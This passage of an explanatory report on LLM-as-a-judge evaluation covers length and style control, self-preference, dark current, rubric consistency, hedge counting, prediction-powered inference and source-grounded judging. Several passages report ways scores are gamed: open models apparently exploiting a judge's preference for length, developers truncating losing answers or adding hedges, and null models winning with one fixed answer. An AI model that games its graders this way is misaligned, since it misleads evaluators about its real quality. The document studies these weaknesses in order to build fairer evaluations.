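Dubois and colleagues asked what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts, which adds up several influences and converts the total into a probability:

probability that the judge prefers the model = logistic(strength + length + difficulty)

Here logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), which is 0.5 when x is 0. The terms are:

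- strength = θ(model) − θ(baseline)
- length = φ × tanh(difference in length / standard deviation of that difference)
- difficulty = (ψ(model) − ψ(baseline)) × γ

θ is a model's general strength, γ is the difficulty of the instruction, and ψ is how much difficulty affects a model. φ is the effect of length on the verdict, estimated separately for each model. The tanh function limits the effect of very long answers. A difference of one standard deviation counts as 0.76, two as 0.96 and three as 0.995.

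To get the length-controlled win rate, the evaluator sets the length term to zero, recalculates the probability for every instruction and takes the average.

Suppose a model is slightly weaker than the baseline, with a strength term of −0.4, and φ is 1. On an instruction where the difficulty term is zero, its answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, so the length term is 0.76. The total is −0.4 + 0.76, or 0.36, which gives the model a 59% chance of winning. Without the length term, the total is −0.4 and the chance is 40%.

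The corrected score still behaves like a win rate. A model scores 50% against itself, and if it scores 40% against a rival, the rival scores 60% against it. Dividing the win rate by the length of the answers would break both rules.

### How much the correction changed

The table shows win rates in per cent when models were asked for concise answers, given no instruction about length, or asked for detail.

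| Model | Concise | Concise, controlled | Ordinary | Ordinary, controlled | Detailed | Detailed, controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |

Across the models tested, the normalised standard deviation across the three prompts fell from about 25% to 10%. The correction worked almost perfectly for Mixtral, but Claude 2.1 still scored 12 points higher with detailed answers than with concise ones. Some of that difference may reflect real quality, since a concise answer can leave out something useful.

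The correction also changed the ranking. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were 44% shorter than the baseline's, rose 20 places. A version of Mistral fine-tuned by the company Snorkel, with answers 28% longer than the baseline's, fell eight. Dubois and colleagues note that the pattern is consistent with open models having exploited the judge's preference for length.

The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. The rise is encouraging but not conclusive, because its p-value was 0.07. Arena's voters also like long answers, so the rise doesn't show that length is irrelevant to quality. More likely, GPT-4 Turbo overvalued length more than the voters did.

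A developer can also exploit the correction by cutting a model's losing answers to a few characters. The regression then attributes the losses to length and removes the effect of length. One GPT-4 model manipulated this way scored 3.7% without length control and 25.9% with it. Dubois and colleagues added a penalty on large values of φ, which lowered the manipulated score to 12.2%. A simpler correction, which averages the win rates on longer and shorter answers, was much easier to exploit, and the same trick gained 40.8 points.

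### Headings, bold text and lists

Arena, the company that now runs Chatbot Arena, applies a similar correction to people's votes. Its rankings use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that model A beats model B is logistic(strength of A − strength of B). Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added terms for each answer's length and its counts of headings, bold passages and lists.

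For length, they used a relative difference:

length difference = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

A 20-token difference is 0.02 on this scale for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens. The regression estimates one coefficient for each style feature and uses it for all models.

Length had by far the largest effect. With all four controls, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models of 2024, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. The researchers warn that length may correlate with real quality. For example, a worked explanation can make an answer both longer and better, and the regression would then remove some of the credit the answer deserves.

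In a later experiment, Arena also controlled for the number of emojis and the tone of the answer. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and controlling for tone lowered Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to insult them. A good answer to "Roast me" is harsh, so removing the effect of tone would penalise a model for doing what the user wanted.

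A program can count emojis, but Arena used Gemini 2.0 Flash to classify tone. This brings back a risk of circularity, because Arena also ranks Gemini models. If Gemini 2.0 Flash tended to label other Gemini models' cheerful answers as neutral, the correction would lower those models' scores too little.

Arena still used style control in 2026. Arena's *FAQ* describes a Bradley–Terry model with extra features for style, and LMArena's *Arena-Rank* provides the public code for it. But the controls vary by leaderboard. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the search leaderboard went back to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model in August 2025 because style affected votes differently there.

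In May 2026, Arena added two corrections for votes collected in the middle of ordinary chats. One corrects for a preference for the answer on the left. The other corrects for an advantage that models had when the model used earlier in the conversation came from the same developer. So even human votes can favour related models, perhaps because they continue the conversation in a familiar style.

In October 2026, Arena also replaced a set of fixed rules with an LLM judge. The rules detected failed commands in sessions where models operate a computer, but they counted some correct tests and empty searches as failures and missed errors hidden by later commands. Style control works partly because a heading is easy to define, but whether a command failed often depends on what the model was trying to do.

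### Biases that length control leaves in place

The regression can remove only preferences that the evaluator has measured. Anything else that affects the verdict, including the judge's preference for its own writing, ends up in the strength term and looks like quality.

Dubois and colleagues had Mistral Large judge AlpacaEval in place of GPT-4 Turbo. Even with the length control, Mistral Large scored three other models 4 to 10 points higher than GPT-4 Turbo had scored them, and itself 12.8 points higher. This self-preference did not change the order of the models in this small comparison.

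A more serious failure involves null models, which give the same answer to every question. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which such models achieved high win rates with LLM judges. One fixed answer, unrelated to the questions, achieved a high length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval. Length didn't explain its wins, so the regression attributed them to the model's strength. A simple program would have caught it by checking whether a model gave identical answers to different questions.

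### Preferences between identical answers

Usami and colleagues also tested whether judges prefer one of two identical answers. They call such a preference dark current, after the small signal that a light sensor produces in the dark. Since the texts are the same, any verdict except a tie is an error, so nobody needs to label the answers.

In a small test, three judges compared 40 identical pairs of ordinary answers and declared a tie every time. When both answers were empty or contained only spaces, Llama 3.1 8B picked a winner in all 80 comparisons. The combined error rate of 67% is misleading because the judge failed only on blank answers. Those 80 comparisons also used just two different prompts, so they are much weaker evidence than 80 separate cases.

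The main test used 102 tasks from RewardBench 2, a set of answers labelled as better or worse. Two Qwen judges made no errors on identical answers. Even so, the true error rate could be as high as 2.9%, because a judge with that rate would have about a 5% chance of making no errors on 102 pairs.

Passing this test is weak evidence that a judge chooses well between different answers, because a judge that always declared a tie would also pass. When Usami and colleagues told Qwen2.5 32B to be stricter about declaring a winner, it still tied on every identical pair, but it picked the answer labelled better in only 59% of comparisons, down from 82%. Ties rose from 1 to 67 of 204 verdicts, while wrong choices fell from 35 to 16. The stricter prompt might suit an evaluator who considers a wrong choice much worse than a tie.

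Answers that differ in wording but not in quality are a better test for style bias. Usami and colleagues wrote 60 pairs in which both answers met the same requirements. Llama 3.1 8B chose a winner every time, but in 58 pairs it chose the same position when the order was swapped. Qwen2.5 14B chose the same answer in both orders in 27 pairs, so something in the wording must have influenced its choice. However, nobody independently checked that the answers in each pair were equally good.

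The researchers could check this in a later test with computer programs. They ran pairs of differently written programs on every input in a fixed range and kept the pairs whose outputs always matched. Three newer judges declared a tie on all 96 pairs. This shows that differences in wording don't always sway a judge, but it doesn't rule out style bias in longer answers, because the programs were simple.

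A judge can also be accurate on average but weak on one kind of task. On another 485 tasks, a newer Qwen judge with the strict prompt picked the answer labelled better in about 80% of comparisons overall, but in only 38% of those that tested whether a model had followed precise instructions. A program may judge those comparisons better, because it can easily check rules such as "use fewer than 50 words".

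### Does the judge follow its own rubric?

Another way to look for hidden preferences is to check whether a judge's reasons account for its verdict. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, tested this on Arena-Hard Auto, which has 500 questions. The judges compared each answer with a baseline on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict.

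The researchers used regression to predict the overall verdict from the five scores. They measured how well the judge followed the rubric as the share of variance explained:

R² = 1 − sum of (verdict − predicted verdict)² / sum of (verdict − average verdict)²

An R² of 1 means the five scores fully determine the verdict, and 0 means they don't help predict it. The researchers also tried a more flexible formula with squares and products of the scores, in case the judge combined them in a complicated way. The table shows the share of the variation in verdicts that this more flexible formula could not explain.

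| Judge | Unexplained variance (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 26.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.6 |
| QwQ 32B, with reasoning | 51.9 |
| QwQ 32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B, with reasoning | 70.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5 |

Feuer and colleagues conclude that rankings from such judges can be largely noise. Their results show that the rubric poorly describes how some judges decide, but unexplained variance isn't necessarily random. A judge that consistently rewarded length would also leave much of the variance unexplained, because length isn't in the rubric. Adding word count to the regression would test this. If it explained much of the remaining variance, the judge would have a bias that length control could reduce.

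Some of the unexplained variance may come from the scoring program, which recorded no preference when it couldn't read a verdict. This would weaken the link between the verdict and the five scores.

Scores on the different criteria were also closely related, with a rank correlation above 0.93 for most pairs. This may be partly because good models are good at most things, but a more complete answer is often less concise, so correlations this high suggest that the judges mostly based all five scores on one general impression. If so, asking a judge to ignore style and score only correctness may not remove the effect of style. A program's count of headings doesn't depend on that impression.

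After Arena-Hard Auto had turned the verdicts into a ranking, the five criteria explained 99.8% of the variance. Feuer and colleagues argue that the ranking method hides the uncertainty in the verdicts. That is partly true, but averaging hundreds of verdicts is also meant to cancel noise. If the verdicts are biased, though, averaging leaves the bias in place and makes the ranking look more trustworthy than it is.

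### Should hedges be controlled too?

EMBER showed that judges mark down hedged answers. An evaluator could correct for this as for length, by adding the difference in hedge count to either regression and then setting it to zero. Whether this makes the score more valid depends on what the reader learns from the hedges.

Models A and B from the earlier example each get 30 of 100 questions wrong and hedge on 30. A hedges on 25 wrong answers and 5 right ones, while B's hedges are unrelated to whether its answers are right. Each model is compared with a copy of itself that gives the same answers without hedges. On the 70 questions where the model doesn't hedge, the two answers are identical and tie. Each tie counts as half a win, which gives the model 35 wins.

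B and its copy are equally useful, so B's win rate should be 50%. Suppose a biased judge picks the hedged answer in only 6 of 30 pairs. B's win rate is then (6 + 35) / 100, or 41%. The regression gives a hedge coefficient of ln(6/24), or −1.39, and a strength term of zero. Setting the hedge difference to zero corrects B's win rate to 50%.

A is more useful than its copy. A fair judge with an answer key would prefer A in the 25 pairs where A hedges a wrong answer, and the copy in the 5 where A hedges a right one. A would win (25 + 35) / 100, or 60%. The hedge coefficient is now ln(25/5), or 1.61, and the strength term is again zero. The adjustment lowers A's win rate to 50%, which removes all the credit A earned for hedging wrong answers.

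| Model and judge | Before adjustment | After adjustment | Deserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, biased judge | 41% | 50% | 50% |
| A, fair judge | 60% | 50% | 60% |
| A, biased judge | 41% | 50% | 60% |

With a biased judge, A and B have the same hedge counts and the same win rates, so the regression adjusts both win rates to 50%, which is right for B but too low for A.

The adjustment can also reduce the penalty for wrong answers. Suppose A competes against a model that gets all 100 questions right, and an unbiased judge looks only at correctness. A loses on its 30 wrong answers and ties on the rest, for a win rate of 35%. But 25 of the 30 losses are on hedged answers, so the regression attributes most of the losses to hedging. Setting the hedge difference to zero raises A's win rate to 46%, although the judge made no mistakes. The difficulty term would prevent some of this if other models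 also struggled with the same questions. A developer could exploit this by adding hedges to weak answers, much as one could by cutting losing answers short.

To tell these cases apart, an evaluator needs an answer key or human labels, and must have the judge compare each hedged answer with an unhedged copy. Wrong answers are the most informative, because a hedge on one does no harm and may warn the reader. A judge that keeps choosing the unhedged copy of a wrong answer is therefore biased. For right answers, a slight preference for the unhedged copy is reasonable.

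With about 200 wrong answers, the test would have a good chance of detecting a judge that chose the plain version 60% of the time. A model that is right 70% of the time would have to answer nearly 700 questions to produce that many. Each model also needs a separate test, because hedges mean different things in different models. Arena's method uses one coefficient for all models, so it would treat A's hedges and B's as equivalent.

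The evaluator could then subtract only the penalty measured on these edited pairs, instead of the whole effect of hedging. A would keep its 60% with the fair judge but still get only 50% with the biased one, which never rewarded it for hedging in the right places. The evaluator would have to use an answer key to measure separately how well A places its hedges, and decide how much weight to give that measure relative to the judge's score.

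## Combining judge scores, marker counts and human labels

An evaluator who has both a judge's score and a hedge count must decide how much to weight each. In a hypothetical honesty benchmark, people rate a sample of the answers for quality, which includes admitting doubt when there is good reason to. The judge's scores correlate at 0.6 with these ratings, while the hedge count correlates at only 0.2 because many hedges are uninformative.

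The evaluator first puts judge scores and hedge rates on the same scale by subtracting the average of each and dividing by its standard deviation. If the judge's scores average 7 with a standard deviation of 1, an answer scored 8 gets +1. If hedge rates average 2 per 100 words with a standard deviation of 1, an answer with a rate of 1 gets −1. The simplest composite adds the two standardized values, so an answer with +1 and −1 gets 0.

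### When a weak signal helps

The correlation between this equal-weight composite and quality depends on r, the correlation between the judge's score and the hedge count:

correlation = (0.6 + 0.2) / √(2 + 2r)

The weights that give the highest correlation are in the ratio (0.6 − 0.2r) to (0.2 − 0.6r).

| r | Judge alone | Equal weights | Best weights | Best ratio, judge to count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
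| −0.3 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 1.7 to 1 |
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 3 to 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 27 to 1 |

With equal weights, adding an independent count (r = 0) makes the score worse. An independent count doesn't repeat the judge's errors, but it adds its own. A random number is also independent of the judge, and adding one would lower the score's correlation with quality to 0.42. An independent count would need a correlation of at least 0.25 with quality to improve an equal-weight composite.

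At r = 0.3, the count adds almost nothing even with the best weights, because the judge's score already contains nearly all of the count's information about quality. The count helps a lot at r = −0.3, which could occur if people value well-placed hedges but the judge marks them down, as EMBER's judges did. Adding the count would then restore some of the credit the judge wrongly removed.

The evaluator can calculate r without any human labels, but needs them to estimate the correlations of 0.6 and 0.2. A small sample gives only a rough idea of the right weights. With 100 rated answers, a measured correlation of 0.2 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 0.38. With 400, the interval is about 0.10 to 0.29.

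Using another language model's ratings would bring back the circularity, since a model that marks down hedged answers could lead to a negative weight on the hedge count. Human ratings are imperfect too. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that human annotators are prone to authority bias and tend to overlook misinformation, so weights fitted to their ratings could reward answers whose errors are hard to spot.

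### Four uses of a count

Including the hedge count in the score makes the score easy to exploit. With equal weights, adding two hedges to a 200-word answer raises its hedge rate by 1 per 100 words, which offsets a one-point drop in the judge's score. Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, reviews research on getting web pages cited in AI search results and argues that a weighted score is defensible only if its weights reflect an explicit objective. For the honesty benchmark, the evaluator would have to decide how many useless hedges to accept for each useful warning.

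A pass-or-fail gate limits what a developer can gain by adding hedges, because hedges beyond the threshold don't raise the score. For example, the benchmark could fail any answer without a hedge to a question that nobody can answer yet. A developer could pass this gate by starting every answer with "I'm not sure". The evaluator could then add easy questions on which a hedge fails, so that a model has to hedge on the unanswerable questions and not on the easy ones. Counting errors can make a gate fail answers that should pass, though. If the program recognised only 30% of hedged answers, the gate would fail the other 70%.

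Reporting the hedge count in a separate column shows where it disagrees with the judge. Martinez describes an experiment in which stuffing a web page with keywords lowered its share of the words in a search answer, adjusted for position, from 19.3% to 17.7%. A language model's rating of the page's visibility rose from 19.3 to 20.2. Averaging the two measures would have shown a fall of only 0.35 and hidden the conflict. A separate column gives developers less reason to add hedges because the count doesn't affect the ranking, but they can still add them and advertise the count. Readers may also forget that models with equal counts can differ in calibration.

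The hedge-word count can also trigger human review, for example when a hedged answer gets a low score from the judge. People then decide whether the score was unfair. A developer who knows the trigger could remove hedges from weak answers to avoid review, so the evaluator should also check some unflagged answers.

If people review a larger share of flagged answers than of the rest, the error rate in each group needs to be weighted by that group's share of all answers. Suppose the program flags 1,500 of 10,000 answers, and people review 300 of those and 100 of the rest. If the judge is wrong on 30% of flagged answers and 5% of the others, the reviewers will find 95 errors in 400 answers, or 24%. The judge's overall error rate is only 8.75% (0.15 × 30% + 0.85 × 5%).

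### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference uses a small sample of human labels to correct the average of a much larger set of judge verdicts. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give this formula for pass rates:

corrected rate = judge's rate on the large set − (judge's rate on the sample − people's rate on the sample)

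Suppose the judge passes 80% of 10,000 answers. On another 400 answers, drawn at random from the same source, the judge passes 81% and people pass 71%. The judge's pass rate is 10 points too high on this sample, so the corrected rate for the 10,000 answers is 70%.

The precision depends on how often the judge and the people disagree. Here they disagree on 16% of the sample. The judge passed 52 answers that people failed and failed 12 that people passed.

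standard error = √(judge's rate × (1 − judge's rate) / 10,000 + (disagreement − bias²) / 400)

With a disagreement of 0.16 and a bias of 0.10, the standard error of the combined estimate is about 2.0 points, compared with 2.3 from the 400 human labels alone. Reaching 2.0 points without the judge would take about 530 labels, so the judge's 10,000 verdicts add as much precision as about 130 more human labels.

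If the judge disagreed with people on more than about 21% of answers, using it this way would be less precise than ignoring it. A tuned version called PPI++ avoids this problem by reducing the judge's influence:

corrected rate = people's rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on the large set − judge's rate on the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. In the example, the best λ is about 0.66, which gives a rate of 70.3% with a standard error of 1.9 points.

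The evaluator can also use a hedge count, by predicting the human ratings from the count and the judge's score together, then correcting the average prediction with the labelled sample. In the honesty benchmark, with a very large number of judged answers, 256 labels combined with the judge's scores would give the same precision as 400 labels alone. Adding the count would reduce the number of labels needed to 240 if r is 0, or about 190 if r is −0.3, ignoring errors in the estimated weights. Developers couldn't raise their scores just by adding hedges, because the labelled sample would correct for any hedges that people didn't value.

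### Tests with real judges

Chen, Lu and colleagues tested these methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models. GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 judged the same answers. The researchers used 10% of the votes for the correction and repeated this with 1,000 random splits of the data.

The uncorrected 90% confidence intervals never contained the true win rate in three of the six combinations of judge and opponent. The PPI++ intervals contained it about 90% of the time, as they should, but they were 27 to 30 percentage points wide. Claude's true win rates were between 45% and 52%, so intervals that wide could not show which model people preferred.

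The judges probably contributed little in this test. Without the judges, the 41 to 49 votes used for the correction would give intervals of about 24 to 26 points by the usual formula. Both judges were also fairly inaccurate. The shares of Claude's wins and losses that they correctly identified added up to between 1.14 and 1.46, where guessing would give 1.

In *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, Divekar (2026) of Amazon reports a clearer gain in product search, estimating how many of the top four results were relevant. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's verdicts on 60,000 queries to 30 human-labelled queries reduced the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50 points. Labelling about 18 more queries would have had the same effect.

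The 60,000 verdicts cost $946, or about $50 for each label saved. But Divekar found that 3,000 queries worked almost as well, which would cut the total cost to about $47.

Divekar also used 100 human labels and 8,400 judgments to rank three versions of a working search system. The judge's scores alone couldn't distinguish the versions. A live test with customers confirmed the ranking, and the best version increased daily sales by about 4%. This is encouraging, although a random guess would rank three versions correctly one time in six.

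The human-labelled answers have to come from the same source as the answers whose scores are being corrected. Labels for last year's systems wouldn't measure a judge's bias towards a new system that contains a copy of the judge. A single correction estimated from a sample pooled across a whole leaderboard wouldn't change the ranking, because it would subtract the same amount, say 10 points, from every system.

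Each system therefore needs its own correction. Splitting the 400 labels evenly among 20 systems would leave only 20 labels for each, and the standard error of each corrected rate would be about 9 percentage points.

### The claim that model judging is always circular

Prediction-powered inference treats a judge's verdict as a guess and uses human labels to estimate how reliable it is. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) criticises systems that treat such verdicts as evidence in their own right. It argues that using one language model to judge another is "circular by construction", however good the models are.

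Romanchuk and Bondar divide software tools into three kinds. Observers report facts about the world, as a sensor or database query does. Computations transform those facts by fixed rules, for example by sorting them. Generators, which include language models, produce new claims. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that a generator's output should never count as an observation.

Their proof assumes a system that treats model and tool outputs as the same kind of statement, accepts every tool result as an observation, and lets statements from language models affect what it accepts as true. In such a system, a model could call a "risk expert" tool that is really another language model. The tool returns "High risk", the system records this as an observation, and the first model's claim appears better supported although nobody has observed anything new.

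This is a weakness in the design of some systems, but it doesn't show that every model judge is harmfully circular. Two doctors' opinions are also the same kind of statement, and a second opinion is still useful if the doctors tend to make different mistakes. Romanchuk and Bondar describe their result as architectural rather than empirical, and say it doesn't cover systems that keep the three kinds of tool apart.

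Separating the tools doesn't guarantee a valid benchmark. A hedge counter is a computation, so its result could count as an observation, but only about an answer's wording.

### Ranking models without human labels

*Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) proves that a judge's verdicts can show which model is better without outside evidence, if the judge meets three conditions. It must give only two scores, such as right and wrong. It must make each kind of error at the same rate for every model, and it must pass right answers more often than wrong ones.

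pass rate = accuracy × share of right answers passed + (1 − accuracy) × share of wrong answers passed

For example, a judge might pass 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. A model with 80% accuracy would get a pass rate of 78%, and a model with 60% accuracy would get 66%. The more accurate model always gets the higher pass rate, even if the evaluator doesn't know the judge's error rates.

However, the models' true accuracies are still unknown. A judge that passes 80% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones would produce these same pass rates if the models' accuracies were 93% and 53%. Measuring the true accuracies requires human labels or an answer key.

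With three or more possible scores, even the ranking may be impossible to recover. Take a judge that scores answers 1 (wrong), 2 (partly right) or 3 (right):

| Model | Answers scored 1 | Answers scored 2 | Answers scored 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 80% | 20% | 2.2 |
| B | 20% | 20% | 60% | 2.4 |

If the judge is always correct, B is better. But if the judge usually gives right answers a 2 and partly right answers a 3, all of A's answers could be right and all of B's only partly right. Scoring more answers wouldn't show which explanation is correct, because both predict the same scores.

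The proof also holds if a judge favours its own answers, as long as the evaluator excludes those scores and has at least two judges and four models. It doesn't cover other biases that affect models unequally. For example, at GPT-4o's error rates in EMBER, a model that got 80% of answers right and never hedged would have a pass rate of about 78%, while one that got 90% right but hedged every answer would have a rate of about 67%.

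A hedge count could reveal this problem. The evaluator could then compare answers only within the hedged and unhedged groups, where the judge's error rates would be more similar. But ranking the two groups together would still require human labels to estimate those error rates.

Vossler and colleagues also developed a statistical method based on their proof and tested it on 19 models with two fairly weak judges. On a set of difficult science questions, the correlation between the estimated and true rankings was 0.82, compared with 0.72 for a simple average of the judges' scores. On MMLU Pro, a broader test, the correlations were 0.82 for the method and 0.83 for the simple average. So judges alone can provide information about a ranking, though the method doesn't always improve on a simple average.

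The method was less reliable on maths problems with three possible scores. Its 95% intervals contained a model's true rank only 56% of the time, or 72% when the researchers allowed the judge's behaviour to vary between models.

### Showing the judge the source

A judge can also do much better when it has the evidence behind an answer. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 the same 1,100 claims, with and without the source document. The three judges' balanced accuracy rose from between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source to between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Balanced accuracy is the average of a judge's accuracy on supported claims and its accuracy on unsupported claims, and guessing would score 0.5.

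The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but paying more didn't make up for the missing source. On another set, which tests how well judges find errors in a text, the worst judge with the source scored higher (0.336) than the best judge without it (0.217). Capability still mattered among judges with the source, since the best of them scored 0.476.

In one example, a user asked what it cost to add a second floor to a house. The system answered that its sources didn't give a cost, although one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. When the judge wasn't shown the sources, it found no error in three attempts. A hedge-word count could also have missed the error by scoring the answer as suitably cautious.

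These results support Romanchuk and Bondar's view that new observations can matter more than a better model. A judge that reads the source is still a language model, but its verdicts agreed with human labels much more often than those of a judge that doesn't. Calling all verdicts from language models circular ignores this difference.

A reference answer is not always a good substitute for the source. The table shows Gemini 2.5 Flash's balanced accuracy on two tasks.

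| Given to the judge | News summaries | Questions with one right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.565 | 0.645 |
| Source | 0.769 | 0.852 |
| Reference answer | 0.552 | 0.919 |
| Both | 0.618 | 0.903 |

A news article can have many good summaries, so a correct sentence may not appear in the reference summary. When the judge had both the article and the reference summary, it wrongly rejected 70% of correct sentences, compared with 31% when it had only the article. This mistake is much less likely when a question has one right answer and the reference gives it.

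Kumar and colleagues also used a judge that doesn't generate text. This small model only checks whether one statement follows from another, and they combined its results with fixed rules. When answers stayed close to their sources, it found 92.7% of errors, compared with 91.5% for the LLM judge, and raised a quarter fewer false alarms. It failed on summaries that paraphrased the source, flagging 96% of the false ones but also 92% of the correct ones.

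A judge that lacks information can do more harm when a model revises its answers to satisfy it. Kumar and colleagues tested this on instructions with requirements that a program could check, such as a length limit. The original answers met 84% of the requirements. After revision based on feedback from a judge that hadn't seen the instructions, they met 70%. Feedback from a judge that had seen the instructions raised the figure to 88%, but simply asking the model to revise its answer raised it to 87%.

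The researchers scored the revisions with the program because a second LLM judge might have shared the first one's errors and counted the damage as improvement.
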